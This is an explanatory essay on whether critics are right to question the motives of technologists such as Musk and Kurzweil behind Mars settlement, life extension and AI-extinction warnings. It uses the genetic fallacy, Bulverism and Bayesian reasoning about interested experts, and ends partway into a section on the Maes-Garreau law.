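# Why the motives of technologists behind transhumanist and extinction-related projects are questioned, and what the evidence shows

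## The people, the projects and the doubts about their motives

Several of the best-known people in the technology industry say they are working to postpone or end death, connect human minds to computers, settle other planets, or keep artificial intelligence from wiping out humanity. Critics doubt that these things can be done. Very often they also doubt the stated motives and suggest different ones.

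In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, filed papers with the American securities regulator ahead of a share sale. The company intends to put people on the Moon and Mars, and gave the danger of extinction as a reason. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," it wrote (Fortune, 2026). Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2025), which discusses a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker on Silicon Valley's plans for the future, had already included criticism of such plans from the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, who said, "The idea of backing up humanity is about getting out of responsibility."

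SpaceX gave a stated motive, the reason a person or company gives for its own actions. The motive Walkowicz described is an attributed one, meaning that someone else says it is the real reason. An attributed motive needs its own evidence, because a critic can't know another person's mind any better than the reader can. Neither statement shows whether a colony on Mars would protect anyone. Deciding that from the motive alone would be the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of how someone came to believe it.

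### The ideas and the projects

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957, as Farman recounts in *Transhumanism* (2022), and a movement formed under that name in California in the 1980s. Many of its early members came from cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them, and others came from a club of space enthusiasts, so the link between life extension and space travel dates from the movement's early days.

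It is less clear who counts as a transhumanist. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, applies the word to anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement, but acknowledges that Ray Kurzweil rejects it. Kurzweil is an inventor at Google and perhaps the most influential writer in the field. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use a broader label, grouping transhumanism with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Broad labels are reasonable in a history of ideas, but they are a poor basis for claims about what a particular person wants.

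The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that it transforms human life. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether people could steer events to survive. Kurzweil is much more optimistic. He argued in a 2005 book, summarised in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), that information technology improves exponentially and predictably, so this century will bring far more than a hundred years of progress at today's pace. He dates the Singularity to 2045. By then, according to the publisher's text for a later book by Kurzweil, people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold.

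An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It would exclude a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could recover. The usual reason for treating extinction differently from such disasters is that it would prevent all future lives as well as end all present ones. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, applies this argument to Mars. Someone who accepts the argument may give a small chance of extinction priority over a near-certain disaster that humanity could recover from, and will sound odd or callous to someone who does not accept it.

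The projects differ a good deal. Life extension is the attempt to slow or reverse ageing, chiefly by biological means such as genetic engineering. Mind uploading is the proposal to copy the pattern of a person's brain into a computer so exactly that the person goes on living there. Brain implants already exist. Musk's company Neuralink intends its implants for disabled people at first and eventually, according to an essay in The Conversation, for keeping humans from being "left behind" by machines. Settling Mars would not change the human body, at least by SpaceX's account, but it is included here because of the extinction argument.

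The founders of some AI companies, most notably OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the dangers of AI as a reason for building it themselves. Outsiders find it hard to understand why they would continue if the technology could kill everyone. The common answer is that somebody will build it anyway, so responsible people had better get there first. *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*, a September 2026 column in La Nación, reports this answer and does not treat it as absurd, but calls it incomplete and adds the "messianic dreams" of the industry's leaders as an explanation.

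### Fear, despair and money

Most of the critics' explanations fall into three groups. One is the death-aversion hypothesis, which holds that fear of death, or grief, drives a person's belief in or work on life extension, mind uploading or the Singularity. In a 2007 interview, published as *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following ''I am a Strange Loop''* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he thought Kurzweil was "terrified by his own mortality". Others point to the early death of Kurzweil's father. Hofstadter expressed some sympathy, but added that Kurzweil's longing to avoid death clouds his scientific objectivity. This second claim is harder to establish, because someone who fears death may still interpret evidence correctly.

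Hofstadter, by contrast, said in the same interview that he would have been extremely upset if AI had come anywhere near human intelligence, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He guessed that Kurzweil's vision was at least centuries away. If Kurzweil's forecast is suspect because he strongly hoped for the outcome, Hofstadter's should be suspect too, because he strongly dreaded it.

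The pessimism hypothesis is the claim that a project such as settling Mars comes from despair about Earth or humanity rather than from weighing risks. The Economist took this view in an editorial that the Oxford Uehiro Centre post quotes and disputes. The editorial said Musk was motivated partly by "a fear as misplaced as it is striking" and recommended going to Mars in hope instead. The Nation's *The Case for Staying on Earth* asks why anyone should listen to "zillionaires who want to abandon ship".

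*Survival of the Richest* (Rushkoff, 2018), probably the best-known text of this kind, is a media theorist's essay about an afternoon with five very rich men from the hedge-fund world. They asked him whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis, and one, who had nearly finished building a bunker, asked how to keep authority over his guards after society collapsed. Rushkoff concluded that for these men the future of technology comes down to "escape", and that they were following the lead of Musk, Kurzweil, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. Because those four technologists were not there, the conversation is hardly any evidence about them, though it is good evidence about the five investors.

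The interest hypothesis is that money, market position or power explains what a person says or builds. An opinion piece in Red Flag, an Australian socialist newspaper, applies it to SpaceX without qualification. It says the company's main purpose is making money, and that Musk talks of a Martian city because he gains when SpaceX looks important. It argues that only a fool could believe a million people will live on Mars within two decades, and that Musk, as a businessman, most likely knows better. Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* agrees that he knows it won't happen. But clever people do believe impossible timetables, company founders perhaps more than most, so an impossible plan is weak evidence that its author is pretending.

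These explanations are hard to reconcile unless Musk only half means what he says about extinction. The Economist assumes that he means it and is wrong to be so afraid, while Red Flag assumes that he does not mean it.

### Why these people attract suspicion

These technologists' motives get a level of scrutiny that rich people in other fields rarely face, partly because of how much the technologists control. CBS News' *SpaceX plans biggest stock market debut ever* reported that the company planned to raise up to $75 billion in its share sale. Musk held 85.1 percent of the voting power before the sale, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). When one person can decide so much, what that person wants becomes a public matter.

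The aims are also strange to most people. Nobody looks for a hidden motive when a builder says he works to earn a living, because everybody recognises that reason. But most people would not be moved by the wish to carry consciousness to the stars, so when someone says he is accumulating wealth for that purpose, they look for a motive that would move them. People naturally think this way, but it is unreliable to judge how likely a motive is by how familiar it is.

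A better reason for suspicion is that these people claim to act for all of humanity without having asked most of it. According to the essay in The Conversation, if AI does threaten extinction, everyone bears the risk while the profits stay private. The essay adds that AI companies have much to gain if the public believes they are close to a power that could create utopia or destroy the world, and that they benefit if governments attend to remote dangers and neglect present harms. The financial interest is even clearer in a share prospectus, since the company issuing it profits if investors believe it.

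Critics' motives can be questioned too. They also write for an audience, and some have books to sell or political views that the criticism fits. A socialist newspaper would expect to find a profit motive behind a rocket company, but it may still be right when it reports one.

### What counts as evidence of a motive

Motives are usually mixed. A surgeon can want both to heal people and to earn a salary, and proof that she wants the salary doesn't show that she doesn't want to heal. A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post says that Musk seems pretty sincere about existential risk, though the coolness and the challenge no doubt play a part, and asks whether it matters which motive is the "true" one if the same end is achieved. Perhaps it matters little as long as all the motives lead to the same act, but it matters more when they would lead to different ones. A useful test of any motive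 is therefore to ask what the person would have done without it. Five kinds of evidence help answer that question.

The most obvious evidence of a person's motives is what they say about them. Musk wrote in 2021 that he was "accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary", and only he has direct access to his reasons. But he was defending his wealth at the time, as Jacobin's *We Don’t Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021) points out. People lie about their motives when it benefits them, and they can also be honest but mistaken. A review in The New Atlantis discusses the memoir of Michael Chorost, who received a cochlear implant and credited his new status as a cyborg, among other things, for his calm when a woman turned him down. The reviewer thinks he was simply learning to behave like a gentleman, and remarks that honest introspection is not necessarily deep. A stated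 motive is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the speaker, who then lacks the usual reason to make it up.

Consistency over time is a partial check on what people say they believe. If a person said the same thing before there was any money in it, the money cannot have produced the belief. Vinge was warning of the end of the human era in 1993, when there was no frontier AI market that such a warning could serve. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the theme as advertising, but it does not show why a given executive repeats it now. A person may keep a sincere belief because it has become useful, and a change of mind that looks like opportunism may come from learning something.

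Private emails, diaries and remarks to colleagues have the advantage of not being addressed to the public. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) repeats a claim from a book by the journalist Karen Hao that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, once told staff they would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a human can). If he said this and meant it, his fear of the technology was not a show for customers. But staff are an audience too, he may have been joking, and the account is third-hand. Private papers also tend to become public through leaks and lawsuits, where someone has chosen which ones to release.

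A costly signal is an act that would mean a heavy loss for someone who did not mean what they say, so it is harder to fake than words and is evidence of sincerity. Suppose that being believed is worth an amount *B*. An act separates the sincere from the insincere only if a sincere person loses less than *B* by doing it and an insincere person would lose more than *B*. If both would lose less than *B*, both will do it, and an observer learns nothing.

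Altman's preparations for disaster show why the details matter when judging motives. He told The New Yorker in 2016, as Harrison Dupré recalls, that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. That is some evidence that he took catastrophe seriously. But the preparations cost little for a man of his means, and gold and Californian land are decent investments even if no disaster comes. Potassium iodide, which was also on the list, protects the thyroid against radioactive fallout and would be little help against a rogue AI. Even an expensive refuge for oneself is evidence of fear but not of concern for anyone else.

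The most informative evidence comes from choices in which the stated aim conflicts with self-interest, as when a founder must give up control or a company must delay a profitable product to keep to its declared purpose. Such choices are scarce, and outsiders seldom know every consideration behind them. Someone may give up money to gain reputation, or take it because they believe the cause needs it. Musk made the latter argument about Mars in 2021. If his wealth is for Mars, any decision that increases it can be presented as serving that goal, so no ordinary business choice could count as evidence against his stated motive.

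Pay can make motives even harder to judge. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion shares. Bloomberg reported that he will receive them in full only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony of at least a million people exists on Mars. Those terms would give someone who cared only about the shares much the same reason to build the colony as someone who cared only about the colony. The two would choose differently if a step helped the colony but cost shareholders a lot of money.

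## Judging a motive and judging an argument

If a court proved that Musk wants a city on Mars only for the billion shares, that would not settle whether the city would protect humanity from extinction. That depends on how likely various disasters are and on whether a colony could survive without supplies from Earth. Proof of his motive would be a reason to give his assurances about the city less weight, and a much stronger reason to hesitate before leaving him in charge of it.

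Critics and defenders of the technologists often confuse three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the person making it is a reliable source, and whether that person should have money or power. Motive has little bearing on whether the claim is true, more on whether the person is reliable, and most on whether they should have money or power. A founder may be right that AI could wipe out humanity and still be a bad choice to prevent it. Good motives don't guarantee accuracy either, and a researcher with nothing to gain may be wrong about the danger.

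### Rejecting a claim because of its source

The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a historical example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim solely by its origin. German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and the Nazi regime supported the research, partly because Hitler hated smoking. When other Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry emphasized the idea's origin in Nazi Germany, which has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

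Some textbooks use the term "genetic fallacy" only for rejecting a claim because of its origin, while others also use it for accepting one. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives an example of each. A politician may support gun control only because a study indicated that she would otherwise lose her seat, but her policy may still be right. Another may support it even though she loses campaign contributions. Voters can admire her courage, but her policy may still be wrong. The same applies to any sacrifice for a belief: someone who gives up a fortune for it has shown that they hold the belief, but not that it is true.

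The circumstantial ad hominem is the most common version in arguments about technology companies. The critic alleges that a person holds a position out of self-interest rather than because of good evidence, and treats that as a reason to reject the position. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, factory owners produce studies showing that their pollution is within the legal limit. The studies serve the owners' interests but may still be sound, and others can check them by measuring the pollution.

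C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, coined the word Bulverism for assuming that a person is wrong and then explaining why they err. In a passage quoted by Worldview Bulletin, the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver discovers the method at age five. His father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The father's claim is true, but neither his wife nor his son checks it.

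In the extract published by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis allows psychological explanations of an error, but says a critic must first "show that a man is wrong". He compares judging a system of thought to checking a sum, where you can only find out whether the answer is right by working it through.

According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, Lewis's two examples were the Freudians, who traced opinions to complexes, and the Marxists, who traced them to economic class. Critics of technologists still use both approaches. The death-aversion hypothesis is a psychological explanation of the kind Lewis disliked, and the interest hypothesis is an economic one. Either may be correct, but a critic who uses one to explain somebody's error still has to show that there is an error. When Hofstadter remarked that Kurzweil was terrified by his own mortality, he also guessed that Kurzweil's forecast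 was off by centuries. His explanation of the mistake can't be more certain than his guess that Kurzweil made one.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock argues that hardly anybody makes the mistake described in textbooks. He thinks people who accuse an opponent of bias are usually warning listeners to be careful, not claiming that the bias proves the opponent wrong. He describes a 2005 public talk on climate change in which a scientist showed a slide claiming that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all the criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist answered that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested by email that such a remark is normally a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments carefully, and the scientist agreed enthusiastically.

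The example supports Hitchcock less than he supposes. The scientist accepted the modest interpretation after a philosopher offered it, and an audience that heard only his first answer could easily have concluded that the criticisms were worthless. Still, Hitchcock is right that there is a legitimate way to question a speaker's good faith. Woods defends it too, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, provided that the doubt stays provisional, so that the speaker can answer it and listeners can drop it if the answer is good.

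### Debunking arguments

The best case for using motives against a belief is the debunking argument. Its aim is to show that a person isn't entitled to a belief, because whatever produced the belief was insensitive to the truth. Take an imaginary forecaster who dreads death and predicts that medicine will abolish ageing by 2045. A debunking argument against him would go like this:

1. The forecaster believes that medicine will abolish ageing by 2045 because he wants it to.
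2. Wanting it would have led him to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. If a person's only grounds for a belief come from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true, the person has no justification for it.
4. The forecaster has no other grounds.
5. Therefore, the forecaster has no justification for believing that medicine will abolish ageing by 2045.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises has to accept that the forecaster's belief is unjustified. That leaves open whether medicine will abolish ageing, since an unjustified belief can still be true. Klement gives the example of the magic eight-ball, a toy that is unreliable because it answers yes-or-no questions at random, but is still right half the time. A critic could conclude that a belief is false only if it came from a process that produces more false beliefs than true ones. Klement calls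 such a process anti-reliable, and his example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. He sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is anti-reliable.

One of Klement's exceptions matters for forecasts with a date. He allows that trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction may be anti-reliable, because such a prediction can go wrong in so many ways that a method with no connection to the truth will nearly always get it wrong. Predictions that ageing will end by 2045, or that a million people will live on Mars within two decades, are detailed in this way. But their detail makes them improbable, and they would be just as improbable coming from someone who did not fear death. A successful debunking argument only returns listeners to the view they held before they heard the forecast, so if they thought it very unlikely then, they should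 think so again.

In practice, most debunking arguments fail because the target has other grounds for the belief. Kurzweil appeals to the growth of computing power, and a critic has to address that whatever Kurzweil feels about dying. It is also hard to show that a wish would have produced the belief regardless of the evidence. Grief may lead a doctor who lost her mother to cancer to study the disease without distorting how she reads a scan. The same method can also look reliable or unreliable depending on how it is described, which Klement mentions as a general problem for theories that tie justification to reliability. A critic may call a forecaster's method wishful thinking while a defender calls it extrapolation from data, and both descriptions may be accurate.

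Debunking works much better against arguments that treat somebody's belief in a claim as evidence for it. Such arguments are common and often sensible. Klement imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he knows. He can reason that he probably got the idea from a reliable source, so it is probably true. People reason similarly when they say that the builders of AI are afraid of it, so it must be dangerous. A critic may fairly reply that the builders have another reason to talk that way. If that reason explains their behaviour equally well, their stated fear no longer supports the claim. This does not affect any separate argument that AI is dangerous.

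### Checking the argument instead of the speaker

Whether a speaker's character matters depends on whether the speaker is giving testimony or an argument. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony, where the listener takes someone's word for something, from argument, where the listener can follow the reasoning. There is little reason to believe a known liar's testimony, but nobody has to take the liar's word for a proof in geometry, so the proof is as good as anyone else's.

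Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the best-known people warning about AI, gave a more exact version in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener who has only their word for it will sensibly believe the geologist. If both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist's advantage almost disappears. But learning that two people have the same credentials does not erase the difference between a strong argument and a weak one.

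Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. When the sprinkler is running, there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. It runs for a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 percent. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 percent. Night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler, so once you know whether the sprinkler is running, the time doesn't change the probability. In the language of probability, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

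He thinks that truth, arguments and experts form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and the arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. A listener who has the arguments in hand no longer needs that evidence:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief, and the right side is its probability given the argument alone. If the expert's belief adds nothing once the argument has been assessed, learning that the expert had a selfish reason for expressing it adds nothing either. Someone who has worked through the case for settling Mars therefore has no reason to change their mind about it on learning that Musk will be paid in shares, or that he is sincere.

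Yudkowsky himself says the equation holds only approximately in real life. A good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and a listener can't make up for that by hearing only the evidence the speaker considered. Some steps in an argument also require judgement that takes thirty years of experience to acquire.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem when the speaker has something to gain. Motives are often most useful as a guide to what to look for. Suppose a drug company publishes four sound trials in which its drug worked and withholds six in which it did not. A reader could check every line of the published papers and still come away with a false belief. The company's motive is not evidence against any of the four trials, but it is a good reason to ask how many trials there were.

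The more serious limit is that most people can't check the argument. Yudkowsky assumes a listener who can follow the technical details, and says they are just impressive noises to anyone else. Few readers can assess a Martian habitat's life-support system. Some of the evidence about AI's dangers is in AI companies' internal test results, which even a qualified outsider may not be able to see. On such subjects nearly everyone relies on testimony, so the speaker's reliability matters again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, most appeals to authority are reasonable, but not when the authority can't be trusted to tell the truth or when the authorities disagree. Critics of the AI companies would say both conditions apply.

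### What an interested expert's warning is worth

People who have to rely on testimony need to know how much to discount it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford measure the strength of an argument by how far it should change a listener's degree of belief. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. On their account, an ad hominem argument can have any strength, depending on the probabilities that go into it.

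In this example, which uses invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the expert would warn in 90 of those. The danger would not be real in the other 900, and the expert would warn in 90 of those too. Half of the warnings would be correct, so a listener who hears one should raise the probability from 10 percent to 50 percent.

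An expert who gains from giving warnings might also warn with probability 0.9 when the danger is real, but with probability 0.6 when it is not. In the same 1,000 cases, this expert would give 90 correct warnings and 540 mistaken ones. A listener who hears a warning should therefore put the probability of danger at about 14 percent (90 of 630).

| Speaker (all figures invented) | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's probability after a warning |
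|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Gains from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% |
| Warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.02 | about 74% |

The expert's interest takes away most of the warning's force, but the warning still raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 14. If the expert would have given the warning regardless of the facts, the estimate would stay at 10 percent. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to warn of a false danger than of a real one, which is the anti-reliability that Klement considers rare. Someone who says that the danger is imaginary because AI companies profit from talk of extinction is mistakenly treating the companies' warnings as evidence of safety, though the profit may be a good reason to ignore them.

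The last row of the table shows why warnings against the speaker's own interest are such strong evidence. That speaker hardly ever gives a false warning, but also stays silent about half of the real dangers, and so can't be relied on to report them.

The result also depends on the listener's initial estimate of the danger. Someone who started at 1 percent would move to about 8 percent after the disinterested warning and 1.5 percent after the interested one. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same expert, agree about the expert's motives and still disagree about the danger.

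Several weak warnings can add up. With these figures, it would take between five and six warnings from interested experts to match one from a disinterested expert. But warnings add up this way only if the experts form their opinions independently, and people who work in the same industry and read the same papers may not.

Nobody knows the true figures for any real executive. The most important figure is the chance that an interested speaker would give the warning even if there were no danger. It is very hard to observe because nobody can rerun history with the danger removed. Much of the dispute about sincerity is about this figure. A critic who thinks the warnings are pure marketing is in effect assuming that the speaker would be just as likely to give them if there were no danger, while a defender thinks the speaker would be much less likely to. Evidence about motives, such as what people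 said before they had anything to gain, matters here because it helps to estimate that chance.

Listeners can also check whether people without the same potential self-interest make the same claim. Many technology executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and philanthropists without that potential self-interest signed it too. A listener who heavily discounts the executives' views still has to assess those of the other signatories.

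### Deciding whom to trust with power

People who ask for money or power are asking others to trust decisions they have not yet made. Nobody knows what those decisions will be, so there is no argument to check, and motives are one of the few guides. Objections that are irrelevant to whether a person's claim is true can therefore be relevant to whether to appoint that person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with a record of sexual misconduct. The record is irrelevant to the person's reasoning about Kepler's astronomy, but relevant to whether they should lead a church or a city council.

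In another of its examples, a plan for a shopping centre turns out to have come from the owner of the neighbouring estate, who is likely to profit from it. That is a good reason to ask the planning commission not to approve the plan until somebody independent has checked its merits, but not a reason to conclude that the plan is bad. Much criticism of the technologists would be stronger if it made the same distinction. For example, someone could accept all of SpaceX's argument about extinction and still object to one man having so much control over the company.

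A founder who proves he is sincere has answered the charge of hypocrisy, but he hasn't shown that anyone should give him control. A selfish manager whose accounts are audited and whose board can dismiss him may be safer than a sincere one whom nobody can remove. Sincerity can even add to the risk, because a person who believes they are saving humanity may accept a great deal of harm along the way.

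### Critics have motives too

The same tests apply to critics. Lewis thought that Bulverism depends on exempting oneself from it. He says the method tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while we have reasons and not causes, a line quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Lewis himself was defending Christianity against people who explained religious belief as a psychological need. That gave him a motive for rejecting such explanations, but his point about the sum is still correct.

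An exchange of letters in a Canadian newspaper, reprinted by Hitchcock, shows how little such charges settle when both sides make them. In 2006 the actress Brigitte Bardot appealed for an end to the annual seal hunt. An executive of the Fur Council of Canada replied by listing her convictions in French courts for inciting hatred and asking whether she was really so compassionate. Another reader answered sarcastically that of course the executive could not be thinking of the fur industry's profits. Hitchcock defends both attacks. He says the press had reported no arguments from Bardot, so her appeal rested on her standing, which was open to challenge. That seems fair, and would apply equally to a billionaire whose forecast gets attention only because he made it. But readers would have learned very little from the attacks about whether the hunt was cruel.

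People who take the dangers of AI seriously also question their opponents' motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the arguments of those who play down the danger by the kind of "mistaken thinking" behind them, and their introduction promises to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly. Later they say that they cannot in good faith judge whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive, which is the better policy. Most of their survey answers the sceptics' arguments, and readers can assess those answers without knowing why the sceptics hold their views. Defenders of life extension sometimes say that their opponents are only coping with their own fear of death, but that claim would need evidence, just as the claim about Kurzweil does.

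Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues say that it is of little or no relevance who makes this argument, and they set out its premises. One is that such talk leads to more hype, more investment and more influence for technology executives, among other effects, and another is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and the success of ChatGPT seems to them a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could help with both present and future problems. Even if the critics are right that talk of extinction has bad effects, the danger could still be real.

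Risto Uuk, one of the paper's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. A suspicious reader could reasonably ask whether Uuk and his co-authors picked the critics' best arguments or only their most popular ones. They say they chose the ones they believed to be the most popular.

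## Ray Kurzweil and the fear of death

Critics who argue that fear of death lies behind the hope for a Singularity usually cite Ray Kurzweil, who has supplied most of the evidence himself. He comes close to saying that he fears death. Hofstadter believed that this fear distorts Kurzweil's forecasts, but the only way to check is to examine the forecasts themselves.

### His father, the boxes and the pills

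Kurzweil was born in 1948 and grew up in Queens, New York. His father, Fredric, a composer from Vienna, gave him piano lessons from the age of six and talked with him about making music by computer. As a student at MIT, Kurzweil wrote a program that matched high-school students with colleges, and sold it for $100,000 plus royalties. Kushner (2009) reports in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a Rolling Stone profile, that Kurzweil spent most of the money on medical bills for his father, who was dying of heart disease. Fredric died in 1970, aged 58, when his son was 22.

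At the time of the profile, Kurzweil had 50 boxes of his father Fredric's letters, music, bills and other papers at home. He planned for microscopic robots to recover DNA from Fredric's grave and memories of him from the brains of people who had known him. An AI would combine these with the papers to produce a new Fredric, perhaps in virtual reality or as a robot. Kurzweil conceded that the result might not be the same man he mourns. Kushner asked what he would say first if the plan worked. After a pause, Kurzweil spoke as if his father were in the room and told him that he had gone on to work on the computer music they used to discuss.

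Kurzweil was also trying to live long enough to see it happen. He took 150 supplement pills a day and received other supplements by intravenous drip once a week. If that failed, he planned to have his body frozen. He also sold a line of supplements with a physician, Terry Grossman.

Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* opens with Kurzweil thinking about what people must feel in their last moments. "It's such a profoundly sad, lonely feeling that I really can't bear it," he says, in a scene described in Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*. He then adds cheerfully that he goes back to thinking about how he isn't going to die. The film presents his father's death as the emotional source of his quest, and Kurzweil says the film helped him realise how much that death had mattered.

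These remarks are good evidence that Kurzweil has a strong aversion to death, since few people would risk ridicule by telling a national magazine that they mean to rebuild a dead parent unless they were serious. But much of what he describes is grief for his father and for the knowledge that disappears whenever someone dies, rather than fear for himself. The pills and the plan to be frozen do concern his own survival, though his father's death from heart disease at 58 also gives him ordinary medical reasons to look after himself.

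His confidence that technology can solve the problem seems to predate his father's death. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he traced it to the Tom Swift Jr. novels, which he read between the ages of eight and ten. In each one, the fate of the human race is at stake, and a boy inventor goes into his basement and comes back with a clever idea. Kurzweil said his family had much the same philosophy. If he remembers this correctly, losing his father didn't create his optimism, though it may have led him to apply it to death.

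### The diagnosis and the replies

Hofstadter made his remark about Kurzweil's terror of death in September 2007, when Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder interviewed him for the Hebrew online magazine Haayal Hakore. They asked whether hardware would be able to run a human soul as software in the foreseeable future, and whether the result would be the same "I". In his answer, Hofstadter discussed Kurzweil's feelings about death before the technology.

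Hofstadter and Kurzweil agree on more than the quotation suggests. Hofstadter, too, thinks of a soul as a pattern, and he accepts that the pattern would be the same soul in another medium if it were fine-grained enough. He mostly disagreed about how soon this could happen. Kurzweil proposed that trillions of tiny robots would record a brain's wiring so completely that engineers could copy a mind without understanding how it works. He expected this to be possible within a few decades because hardware improves so fast. Hofstadter doubted that speed, but he offered no calculation of his own and said he was no futurologist. He also found the vision selfish and repugnant, though that has no bearing on when it might arrive.

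In that interview, the only evidence he gave of the terror was the intensity of Kurzweil's hopes, so the terror can't count as a further reason to distrust those hopes.

Two years later, Lyons (2009) reported in the Newsweek article *I, Robot* that some of Kurzweil's associates privately held a similar opinion, believing that fear of death drove his ideas more than solid science did. One of them, a scientist about to teach at Singularity University, a summer programme run by Kurzweil, spoke of "the single most public midlife crisis" that any man had ever gone through. The scientist asked not to be named, to avoid publicly criticising a colleague.

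As a colleague, the speaker may have noticed things that strangers couldn't, and someone about to teach on Kurzweil's programme had no obvious wish to harm him. But the speaker only made a quip about his character, without describing anything he did or said in private, and readers can't ask an unnamed person how they know.

The science journalist John Horgan wrote in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008. Horgan later began to wonder whether Kurzweil was only repeating the message to sell books, lectures, supplements and courses. Lyons put Kurzweil's schedule at 70 speeches a year for $30,000 each, which comes to $2.1 million. Kurzweil's habit of taking 150 pills a day suggests that money isn't his only motive, though the habit also advertises the pills if he sells them.

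Kurzweil has responded more directly to the claim that he is certain he will live forever than to the claim that he fears death. When Lyons wrote that Kurzweil was completely sure he would live forever, Kurzweil replied in a letter to Newsweek that he had not said this. He wrote that he thought he had a good chance of living until medicine could extend life radically, but that he could get an incurable disease the next day. In March 2024 he again distinguished a good chance from a certainty, saying that a ten-year-old with decades ahead might die tomorrow, as reported in Τα Νέα's *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026).

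Kurzweil was much less cautious about the timing of the Singularity than about his own survival. When Kushner asked whether he could be wrong about the Singularity, he allowed that it might take a few years longer but couldn't imagine being significantly off. The claim that hope has distorted his judgement concerns this confidence in the technology, and his letter to Newsweek doesn't answer it.

Kurzweil tends to respond to claims about his fear of death with claims about his critics' psychology. In the film he says that people who claim to have accepted death are fooling themselves, and that those who reject his ideas feel threatened by them. Hofstadter explained Kurzweil's views by psychology too, and Kurzweil has no better evidence for his explanation. Scientific American's reviewer objects that Kurzweil never seems to consider that well-informed people might disagree with him because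 they are right. The reviewer also notes that he never addresses on camera whether his father's death might bear on his certainty that the Singularity will come in his lifetime.

### The Maes-Garreau law

If fear of death biases forecasts, a forecaster who badly wants to be rescued should predict that the rescue will come just in time. Kushner heard that some of Kurzweil's colleagues were whispering about this, because the Singularity seemed due at a convenient time for him.

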